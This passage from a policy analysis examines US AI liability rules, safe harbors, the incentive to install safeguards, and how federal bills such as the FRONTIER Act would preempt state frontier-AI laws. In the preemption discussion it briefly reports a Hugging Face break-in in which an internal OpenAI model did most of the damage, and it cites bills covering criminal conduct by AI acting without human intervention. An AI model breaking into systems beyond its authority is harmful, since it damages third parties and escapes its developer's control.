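Colorado's 2024 law required more for a defense. A company had to cure the violation it had found and follow NIST's framework or a comparable one. Governor Jared Polis signed a scaled-back replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The original law had not yet taken effect, so no court ever applied its defense.

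In Utah, a company can test an AI product under an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can offer lower fines and time to fix violations. A 2025 Utah law also gives suppliers of mental-health chatbots a defense to some claims if they have written, filed and followed a safety policy developed with licensed therapists. Such a condition suits a product with one purpose but would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model.

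An early version of California's SB 813 would have gone beyond state penalties by protecting a developer in lawsuits over injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified its model. Newsom signed a later version in 2026 as a law on auditors, and it is unclear whether any of that protection survived. A certifier that the developer chose would face the same kind of pressure as an IVO, but more of it, because its certificate could save the developer billions of dollars in damages.

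### Shields against the largest claims

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for the worst disasters if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. The bill covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by an AI acting with no meaningful human intervention. Like the FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs, the bill would have left victims of smaller accidents free to sue.

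The conditions were also weak. A developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it could abandon the protocol afterward. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about the released ones, even if the models did poorly in the evaluation. On a literal reading, that route excused even recklessness, because it treated the developer as having met every condition in the subsection, including the one against recklessness.

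OpenAI testified for the Illinois bill, which its sponsor called "an initiative of OpenAI". Anthropic opposed it in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, who teaches AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on the Rhode Island and New York bills, called the Illinois approach "pretty indefensible".

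In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability safe harbor and had merely been silent about it, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety. But developers had to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted the safe harbor, so very little of the bill would have been left without that provision.

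OpenAI later endorsed SB 315, the audit law that Illinois enacted. SB 3444 missed its deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It will expire in January unless the legislature revives it.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. The bill offers a narrower immunity, which would protect a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documents about the model and keep them current, and would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly.

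The reasoning is that a doctor who knows an AI's limits is better placed than its developer to catch a mistake in a particular case. But if the AI recommends a dangerous dose that any careful doctor would have trusted, the doctor is not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient gets no compensation from either.

### One safeguard under five rules

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $100 million in expected harm each year (0.5% of $20 billion), so it is worth buying. A developer that could pay for the whole disaster would buy the safeguard, because its expected damages would fall by $100 million a year.

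A developer that can pay at most $5 billion would save only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion) from the safeguard, so it would not buy it. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof" because no court can make it pay in full. The developer would need at least $10 billion at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself.

| Rule | Yearly saving to a developer that can pay $20 billion | Yearly saving to one that can pay $5 billion | Who buys the safeguard |
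|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $100 million | $25 million | Only the richer one |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $25 million | Only the richer one |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Both |
| $1 billion cap on damages | $5 million | $5 million | Neither |
| Safe harbor for publishing a plan | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |
| Safe harbor for installing the safeguard, with strict liability otherwise | $200 million | $50 million | The richer one; the other breaks even |

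**Negligence.** A court should find it careless to leave out a safeguard that costs half as much as the harm it prevents. But the developer owes damages only for disasters that the safeguard would have prevented, which is half of them. If these odds are the only evidence, every claim would fail, because a plaintiff has to show a more than 50% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the disaster. Even the richer developer would then have no reason to buy the safeguard. To win, plaintiffs would need logs or other evidence of how the disaster happened, which gives a careless developer a motive to keep poor logs.

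Strict liability removes that problem, because the developer pays for every disaster its model causes. It does not change the saving from the safeguard, but the richer developer still expects to pay $100 million a year after installing it, compared with nothing under negligence. If the model earns only $80 million a year, the developer will look for a better safeguard or withdraw the model. Withdrawal would be a mistake if users gain far more from the model than the developer earns.

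**Compulsory insurance.** An insurer that knew the odds would charge $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit. The $5 billion developer would then buy the safeguard to save $100 million a year in premiums. If the law required only $5 billion of cover, the saving would fall back to $25 million. The insurer also has to inspect the safeguard, because charging the same premium with or without it would remove both developers' incentive to buy it.

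An insurer willing to sell $20 billion of cover may be hard to find. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Nuclear power offers a possible model. Each reactor operator buys about $500 million of cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each one's share of such a pool would be billions of dollars, and careful developers would pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

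**A damages cap** of $1 billion would give neither developer a good reason to buy the safeguard. But a high cap combined with required insurance could work better than ordinary law. If Congress capped damages at $12 billion and required developers to insure up to that amount, the safeguard would save $60 million a year in premiums. The $5 billion developer would then buy it, and victims of a disaster would receive $12 billion instead of $5 billion.

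The effect of a safe harbor depends entirely on its conditions. If a developer can qualify by publishing a plan that costs $1 million, it will publish the plan and skip the safeguard. The richer developer, which would have bought the safeguard under ordinary liability law, would no longer have a reason to buy it.

If the condition is the safeguard itself, and strict liability applies to everyone without it, a developer that installs it avoids all of its expected damages instead of half, which is enough for the $5 billion developer to break even. But victims of the remaining disasters would get nothing, and the government would have to know in advance which safeguard to require. If it does know, it could order developers to install the safeguard and fine them more than $50 million a year for refusing.

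Weil has proposed another way to reach judgment-proof companies, in which courts would award extra damages for small accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. In this example, the smaller developer could not pay $15 billion of the damages from the disaster, so the missing incentive is 0.5% of that, or $75 million a year. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance each year of causing a $20 million accident, and that the safeguard would halve this chance. To restore the full incentive, a court would have to add $1.5 billion to the damages for that accident, or 75 times the harm. The Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards above nine times the harm are constitutional.

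### Whether meeting a federal standard should be a shield

Anthropic thinks a person injured by an AI model should be able to sue its developer as before, even if the developer did everything that a future federal standard required. Its framework would not give developers who comply with federal law "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". As a developer, Anthropic would have to face those suits itself, although it could afford them more easily than a smaller rival.

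Under the AI LEAD Act, violating a safety regulation would make a product defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. A court could consider compliance as evidence for the defendant, but compliance alone would not shield it from liability.

The best case for a liability shield assumes that the standard is good and that a competent agency applies it to each model. The agency can weigh a design's effect on all its users, while a jury sees only the person who was hurt. One jury might blame a developer whose chatbot kept talking to a suicidal user, and another might blame a rival whose chatbot ended the conversation. If the agency had studied the question and required one of these designs, it would be unfair to hold the developer liable for complying. Without a shield, the developer might also withdraw a useful medical feature, because it would pay for the injuries but collect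 only a small part of the benefit. A shield would also encourage developers to be candid about bad test results, much as a safe harbor does for incident reports.

American law already accepts this argument in some areas. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal law protects makers of medical devices from many state claims when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has fully reviewed and approved the device. A year later it refused to give drug makers similar protection from claims about their warnings. Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers in 1986, but it also created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines.

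None of the federal AI proposals would offer as much in return for a liability shield. The FDA approves a specific device for a specific use after examining evidence that it works. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model even if CAISI advised against it, so a shield for compliance would protect a developer that took the tests even if its model failed them. METR doubts that anyone can yet verify a model's alignment, which is another reason not to treat a government review as conclusive.

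The AI LEAD Act's rule is therefore a better choice for now. If Congress wants a liability shield, it could limit it to the model version and the danger that the agency reviewed and approved, so a developer cleared of biological risk could still be sued over a cyberattack. A developer that withheld information from the agency would lose the protection. A fund like the one for vaccine injuries could pay the victims.

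### What liability has done in other industries

There is little evidence from AI itself. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raine family sued in August 2025, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations that November, after several families had sued. But both companies also faced bad publicity and questions from officials, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

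Medicine offers better comparisons. Active-duty soldiers generally can't sue over their treatment in American military hospitals. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found in 2019 that hospital spending on these patients was about 5% lower as a result, with no measurable harm to their health. This suggests that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to order some care that does no good. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in 2022 that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages, so that fear also seems to prevent some injuries.

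Liability can also change how careful potential victims are. In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes that were more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that accidents in the affected planes then fell by about 14%, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. This finding is a good argument against strict liability where users control the risk, as a company does when it gives an AI agent its passwords. It has little bearing on people who never used the product, such as the patients of a hacked hospital.

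The studies closest to the case of the $5 billion developer are about companies that can avoid paying for the damage they do. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% after a 1998 Supreme Court decision gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Judson Boomhower found that when Texas began to require oil and gas producers to post bonds against the cost of environmental damage, about 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most of these were small, and they were more likely to have poor environmental records. Pollution problems then fell sharply.

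Boomhower's result supports compulsory insurance for AI, but the risk in Texas was easier to price because bond sellers had long experience with abandoned wells and the cost of plugging them. An insurer asked to cover a $20 billion AI disaster would have no such experience, and could be wrong about the 1% chance by a factor of ten in either direction.

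## Which state laws a federal statute would displace

Rhode Island's legislators could pass a strict-liability bill next year, and California's could turn the state's November recommendations into binding safety standards. Congress could override both. This power, called preemption, comes from the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". A few words in a federal bill's preemption clause can determine whether a state law stays in force.

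### Express, conflict and field preemption

Preemption is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. In 2016 the Supreme Court told judges reading such a clause not to presume that Congress meant to spare state law, though some lower courts still presume this in injury cases. A carelessly worded clause can therefore displace more state law than its drafters intended.

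Under conflict preemption, a federal statute can displace a state law even if the statute has no clause saying so. This happens if nobody can obey both state and federal law, for example if a state ordered developers to publish the details of a bioweapons test and a federal rule forbade it. It also happens if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, which is a much looser test. In 2000 the Supreme Court applied this second test to reject a suit over a car with no airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Court rejected the suit even though the federal statute had a clause preserving common-law suits (those based on rules that judges developed).

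Field preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it meant to exclude state regulation, even rules that match the federal ones. Nuclear safety is the usual example. States can't set radiation standards for reactors, but in 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under state law over a worker's plutonium contamination. State-law suits can therefore survive even in a field Congress has occupied. No federal AI statute comes close to occupying a field yet.

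### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, as the federal minimum wage does, while a ceiling bars stricter state requirements. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, a state could shorten the deadline to 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. One statute can use both, with a floor for security and a ceiling for the format of reports.

The three newest federal bills, including Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum standards that states could exceed. They need to specify how a court should compare a state law with the federal one. Suppose the federal law requires a report within 72 hours and a yearly audit, and a state requires a report within 24 hours but no audit. A court that compares the laws provision by provision would uphold the state's deadline, but a court that compares them as a whole might find the state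 law weaker and strike down the deadline too.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution, treaties and federal laws override conflicting state law. An executive order or agency regulation does so only if a statute or the Constitution gives the President or the agency the power to make the rule. In 2005 President George W. Bush directed state courts to give effect to a ruling by the International Court of Justice about Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that the President's memorandum did not bind the state.

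A president can still put pressure on states, mainly by suing them or withholding money. *Artificial Authority* (Estrada, 2025) examined both before the December 2025 order. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended limiting federal funds for states whose AI rules were "unduly restrictive". But Congress controls spending, so an agency needs its permission to add such a condition. Congress must state its conditions clearly, connect them to the purpose of the money, and not coerce the states. Estrada concludes that penalizing states "by executive fiat" raises constitutional concerns.

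The government can argue in court that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Estrada thinks laws like Colorado's are open to that challenge. The argument would be hard to win against SB 53, because in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

### From the moratorium to the March framework

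House Republicans made the first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws in May 2025, when they passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that singled out AI, and Bullock writes that it would have replaced them with "essentially nothing". Senators turned it into a condition on federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. A compromise to shorten it to five years failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill.

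Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on December 11, 2025, that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some of the money in a $42 billion broadband program. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether their existing powers could displace state rules.

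SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 AI law, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law in May. The suit may have contributed, but legislators had been trying to scale the law back since 2025. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws, and no court appears to have held that the December order displaces a state law.

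In March 2026 the White House published a short framework for AI legislation. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, but to let them keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, their zoning powers over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. It also asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Depending on its wording, such a clause could have ended lawsuits like those over the Florida State University shooting, but neither of the House texts that followed includes one.

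### The two House clauses

The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of June, the Great American AI Act, would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Development" meant what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing the goals of training, doing the training and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The draft spared three kinds of state law:

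- Laws of general applicability.
- Remedies existing under a state's common law.
- Rules on activities that occur "upon or after the deployment" of a model.

The bar would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, takes a different approach. It lists three subjects on which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

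1. Disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including its test methods and results.
2. Audits, evaluation or verification by a third party, where these relate to catastrophic risk.
3. Reports to government about safety and security incidents.

It exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules on how people and businesses use AI, laws that protect minors, and rules on what state governments buy and use. Its preemption has no end date, so only another act of Congress could let states regulate the preempted subjects again.

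In return, state attorneys general could sue over violations of the federal rules on independent verification organizations, but a federal suit over the same violations would block or pause a state's suit.

### Six state laws under both clauses

Three of the six entries in this table are existing laws: SB 53's framework duty, Illinois's audit requirement and ordinary negligence law. The other three represent kinds of law that states have passed or might pass.

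| State law | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Doubtful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to publish and follow a framework | Falls | Duty to publish probably falls; duty to follow is doubtful | "new"; "disclosure" |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Probably falls | Falls | "specifically regulating" |
| Minimum standard for weight security | Probably falls before deployment, survives after | Probably survives | "prior to its deployment" |
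| Chatbot law for minors | Depends on whether developers must retrain the model | Survives | "specifically regulating" |
| Strict liability for AI developers | Probably survives for deployed models | Probably survives | "upon or after the deployment"; "target" |
| Ordinary negligence | Survives | Survives, with some doubt about rules specific to AI | "requirement" |

The June draft would displace most of SB 53's framework duty, because a framework is largely a plan for deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. California might keep a few parts, such as the requirement to plan for incidents after release.

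It is unclear how much of SB 53 the FRONTIER Act would displace. The first subject the Act would preempt covers the "disclosure" of a developer's policies, but SB 53 also requires the developer to follow them. California could argue that it may still sue a developer that breaks a framework published under the federal law. A court might accept that argument, or it might decide that the duties to publish a framework and to follow it can't be separated.

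The word "new" creates more doubt. It could mean obligations that a state adopts after Congress passes the bill, in which case SB 53 and the other two frontier laws would survive. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal act, in which case California could enforce a matching duty but not a stricter one. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that its sponsors meant to displace existing statutes, though "new" fits that aim poorly. Congress could delete "new", or replace it with "different or additional" to let states enforce matching rules.

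**Illinois's audit.** The FRONTIER Act would most clearly displace this requirement, because auditing is the second subject on its list. The June draft would probably displace it too. Illinois could argue that its auditor checks paperwork and does not regulate how anyone develops a model, but much of that paperwork concerns tests before release. According to Bullock, even commentators who read the draft narrowly thought it would displace the three frontier laws. Illinois has also agreed in advance to defer to a federal rule that requires equivalent audits.

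Suppose a state sets a minimum standard for weight security by letting no more than 50 people at a developer have access to a frontier model's weights. The June draft would displace this rule before deployment if guarding the weights counts as "development". It arguably does, because the draft defines the term to cover acts "with respect to" a model before its deployment. The state could then protect the weights of a model already on sale but not those of a stronger one still in the laboratory, even though the stronger model needs more protection.

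Under the FRONTIER Act, the cap would probably survive because a limit on access isn't a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. But the state couldn't require the developer to publish its security practices, hire an outside team to test them or report a theft of the weights. To enforce the cap, the state would have to rely on subpoenas, whistleblowers and whatever information the federal government chose to share.

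Many states require chatbots to avoid sexual conversations with children or to respond safely when a child mentions suicide. The FRONTIER Act explicitly exempts these laws from preemption, and gives laws on age verification, parental controls and content promoting self-harm as examples.

The June draft has no such exemption, so the result depends on how courts read "specifically regulating". Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses that phrase. He considers it narrower than "relating to", which would cover any law that mentioned AI, but broader than the federal spam law's "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice.

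Bullock's main precedent is a 2012 Supreme Court case about another California pig law. A federal statute bars states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a state law addressed to chatbot operators might function as a command to retrain the model, and so be displaced. The law should survive if an operator can comply by adding an age check or a filter. Bullock thinks Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act might or might not be displaced, because companies could realistically comply with it only during training.

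On the same reading, the draft would reach well beyond the frontier laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace a California law on disclosing training data, Texas's TRAIGA, and the law that Colorado passed this year to replace its 2024 act.

**Strict liability for AI developers.** A statute like Rhode Island's first bill would not fit two of the June draft's exemptions, because it singles out AI and creates a remedy that the common law lacks. To avoid being displaced, it would have to qualify as a rule on what happens after deployment. It probably would for a model on the market, since the developer pays only when the model hurts someone and the statute sets no rules for training. A developer would argue that the threat of damages effectively regulates training.

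The state's argument is weaker if a model does harm before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where an internal OpenAI model did most of the damage. The draft defines "deploy" as making a model "available for use" but does not specify by whom. If use by the company's own staff counts, the statute could cover the break-in. Otherwise, developers would be strictly liable for released models but perhaps not for unreleased ones, which they would have tested least.

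The FRONTIER Act would probably not displace the state statute, because liability is not one of the bill's three subjects. The developer would point out that the bill exempts only laws that do not "target" AI developers, and that this statute plainly does. But the statute needs an exemption only if the bill would otherwise displace it.

Both texts preserve **ordinary negligence** law as generally applicable law, and the June draft also expressly protects common-law remedies. The July bill dropped that protection and bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" on the three subjects. The Supreme Court interpreted "requirement" in a 2008 medical device case to include common-law duties. If a state court ruled that a careful developer would have hired outside testers for a dangerous model, the defendant could argue that the ruling is a state requirement on auditing that targets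 AI developers. That argument is probably wrong, because the court would be applying only the general duty of care, but Congress could rule it out by restoring the June language.

A federal statute can also leave a negligence claim in place but make it harder to prove. The family suing Alder over its stolen model relied on two promises in the framework that California required Alder to publish. If the FRONTIER Act let Alder stop publishing a framework, a family suing over a later theft might have no broken promise to show a jury. That family would also lose the argument that a violation of SB 53 creates a presumption of negligence.

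### What the July list leaves open

The FRONTIER Act's list names neither substantive security duties nor liability, and it doesn't mention bans on particular models or uses. California's November recommendations show how much room that leaves:

| California's recommendation | Result under section 9 |
|---|---|
| State sets baseline safety standards | Probably survives |
| Independent testing during training, deployment and development | Falls, as third-party evaluation |
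| State can order an emergency shutdown | Probably survives |
| Cap on using AI to design its successors | Probably survives |

A state could therefore forbid a developer to release a model that helps novices make pathogens, but couldn't require an outside evaluator to check whether a model does. It also couldn't create a licensing system, because the second subject includes any requirement to obtain certification, registration or "other approval" before release. The bill would displace the duties that inform states about models but leave states the stronger power to restrict them, so it wouldn't remove states from frontier safety regulation.

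Developers would dispute that reading by pointing to the exemption for rules on use, which applies only if the state imposes no "substantive obligations" on developers with respect to "model development, training, evaluation, or release". They would argue that this condition makes sense only if Congress thought it had barred states from regulating those subjects at all. A state would answer that the condition limits an exemption and can't add to the list. The state has the better reading of the text, but a judge who thought Congress wanted a single national rule might favor the developers' reading.

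Conflict preemption could also limit the authority left to the states. A developer can usually comply with both a federal security rule and a stricter state one by following the stricter rule. A state shutdown order is harder to reconcile with the federal scheme. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce examines a model, finds no imminent catastrophic risk and lets it stay on the market, and California then orders it off. The bill makes the Secretary's emergency power exclusive only among federal officials, which suggests that states may still act. But the developer would compare its case to the one about the car without an airbag and argue that Congress had left the choice to the Secretary. Congress should resolve this question in the statute, because otherwise a court would have to do so during an emergency.

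In other places the list covers more than it needs to. Section 9 protects any company that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, while the act's duties apply only to those that train frontier models. Cedar, the hypothetical company whose efficient model falls below the federal threshold, would have no federal duty to publish anything about catastrophic risk, and no state could impose one. The third subject on the list also covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. A state might therefore be unable to require developers to report when a medical chatbot injures an adult patient, even though the federal act wouldn't require it either. Limiting section 9 to the developers and incidents that the act covers would close both gaps.

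### Anthropic's condition and its leaked draft

In its June framework, Anthropic proposed that Congress displace state law only if it also enacts strict federal rules, at least as demanding as the framework's own strongest measures. Even then, Anthropic would limit preemption to specific functions that Congress expressly takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators.

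The framework also proposes that courts not infer that Congress occupied the whole field or displaced a state law by implication, which would help prevent a repeat of the airbag decision. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states, reversing the 2016 approach for this law, and state statutory and common-law claims would survive. Of the six laws in the exercise, only the framework duty and the audit would clearly be at risk under these terms. Part of the weight-security minimum might also be at risk if Congress expressly took over security.

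On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft would displace the three frontier laws and leave child-safety laws in place, much as the FRONTIER Act would. But it would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would therefore displace California's proposed shutdown power, which the FRONTIER Act would probably leave in place.

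The federal rules in the draft are also weaker than the June condition seems to require. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the June framework had suggested exploring a licensing system. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To stop a dangerous model, it would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Court enforcement is consistent with the framework, which listed it as a possible safeguard against an overbearing agency, but it is not one of the framework's strongest measures. Hashim does credit the draft with good security provisions and with ways of handling containment failures, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

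Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that preemption in AI safety should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the draft preserved whistleblower laws and common-law liability and favored the states where its language was ambiguous. He promised to revise it to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said that one reason to include preemption is that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level.

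Mowshowitz is not satisfied because he doesn't think the draft was the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic says it requires before states give anything up. Judged by the company's own June text, he is right. The promised revision would fix part of the problem with state powers, but it would not strengthen the federal rules. Preserving common-law liability also has a limit that Cimino's summary does not mention. If state courts can't suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, a plaintiff could still collect damages after a disaster but might not be able to get a state judge to stop the developer beforehand.

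## One national standard or state rules: the arguments and the evidence

The case for preempting state AI laws usually starts with how many there are. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states this year in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But most bills never become law. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025.

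These totals depend on what each source includes. For 2025, Babwah Brennen counts 159 laws, while MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws and 1,208 bills. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a count of 589 bills, which is lower because it excludes bills that don't concern private companies. Many of the excluded bills covered the government's own use of AI, which was the most common theme in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, with 223 bills.

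### Where the patchwork is

Very few of these laws concern frontier models. By Babwah Brennen's count, states have passed about 270 AI laws since the start of 2025, including Illinois's in July. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois make up about 1% of them. Connecticut adopted one part of their approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. By contrast, 14 of this year's laws regulate companion chatbots and at least six restrict health insurers' use of AI.

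The chatbot laws differ a great deal. Oregon lets individuals sue, and Maine bans therapy chatbots. According to Engine, Tennessee makes it a felony to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support. A five-person company whose conversational app has users in all three states would struggle to comply with all three laws.

Frontier rules have become more similar. CSIS compared six state bills with the European Union's code of practice, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and an earlier proposal from Anthropic. All nine shared four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. They differed mainly in scope, such as how large a model must be and which harms count, but the three state laws now share most of those definitions too. Even Engine, which complains about inconsistency elsewhere, describes frontier rules as coalescing.

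"Patchwork" is therefore a fair description of state rules on chatbots, insurance and consumer protection, but not of frontier law. Congress could displace all three frontier laws without helping the small company with the conversational app. The FRONTIER Act would do roughly that, because it leaves in place state laws that protect minors and rules on how businesses use AI.

### What compliance costs

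The cost argument holds only if each additional state law adds to what a developer already spends on compliance, and adds enough to matter. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this added cost for frontier developers, although SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, warns that inconsistent laws "can increase compliance costs" but gives no figure. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, which would pay those costs.

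The closest thing to an official cost estimate is for the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $100 an hour, that is about $33,000 per company. Three trade groups, including CCIA, called the estimate far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that the cost would be between $570,000 and $815,500.

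Rinehart calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Suppose the highest guess is right, and complying with one state's law costs a developer $815,500 a year. If every state required completely separate work, three states would cost about $2.4 million, or half of 1% of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold. Fifty states would cost about $41 million, or 8%. Cost is therefore a weak reason to replace three similar state laws with a national standard, but it would be a strong one if all fifty states passed different laws. The guess covers only reporting, though, and an audit like Illinois's could cost much more.

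The very large cost figures in this debate come from other kinds of law. Economists working for California estimated that the state's privacy rules on automated decisions would cost $835 million in the first year, and that the related risk assessments would cost $6,768 per business. The totals are high because the state's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, while the frontier AI laws cover perhaps a dozen.

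### When one state's rules reach everyone

Developers sell the same models in every state, so a rule in one large state can change the models people use in all the others. *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article, warned in 2025 that California could effectively "dictate AI policy for the rest of the country". The objection is that people in Texas live under rules made by California legislators, whom they can't vote out.

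There is good evidence that one state's strict rules can become the national standard. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with Europe's privacy law. But this undercuts the argument from cost, because developers who follow one strict set of rules everywhere don't pay to comply with fifty. The more supporters of preemption are right that California governs the country, the less they can claim that fifty states pull developers in different directions.

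The objection also matters more for some rules than for others. When California makes a developer publish its framework, Texans can read it for free and lose very little. A ban on selling a model in California could affect mostly Californians, because developers can block users by location. But a limit on how developers train models would affect everyone, as would California's recommended cap on using AI to design its successors. The case for a national decision is strongest for rules like those.

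In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), economist Patrick McLaughlin compares state AI rules to the tollbooths that slowed shipping on the medieval Rhine. The comparison fits the filing charges in New York and Illinois, which each state collects separately, better than it fits safety frameworks, because a developer can write a single framework and post it for all fifty states.

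### Secrets and testing skill

Some of the knowledge needed to judge a frontier model is classified. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have the resources and access to classified systems.

CAISI can test models in classified settings and no state has a comparable capability, so the federal government should do the testing. States can keep their other powers even if it does. None of the three state frontier AI laws requires state officials to test a model or judge whether it could help build a weapon. The laws require developers to publish plans and report incidents, and they let attorneys general sue over violations, which takes more legal than scientific expertise.

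The argument would be stronger if California adopted its November recommendations, under which the state would set its own safety standards. Even then, California could rely on CAISI's test results, but Congress would need to give states access to them because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform.

### What Congress has done so far

Defenders of state law first point to Congress's inaction. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee memo opposing the 2025 moratorium, says Congress has failed for two decades to pass meaningful rules on AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed around the same time, is a narrow exception. Congress has a similar record on data privacy. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), experts say Congress will probably not pass a privacy law in 2026 either, so states keep writing their own.

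The executive branch has struggled too. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission both missed the March deadlines in President Trump's order against state AI laws. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, supports federal authority over AI but concludes that "a regulatory patchwork seems inevitable."

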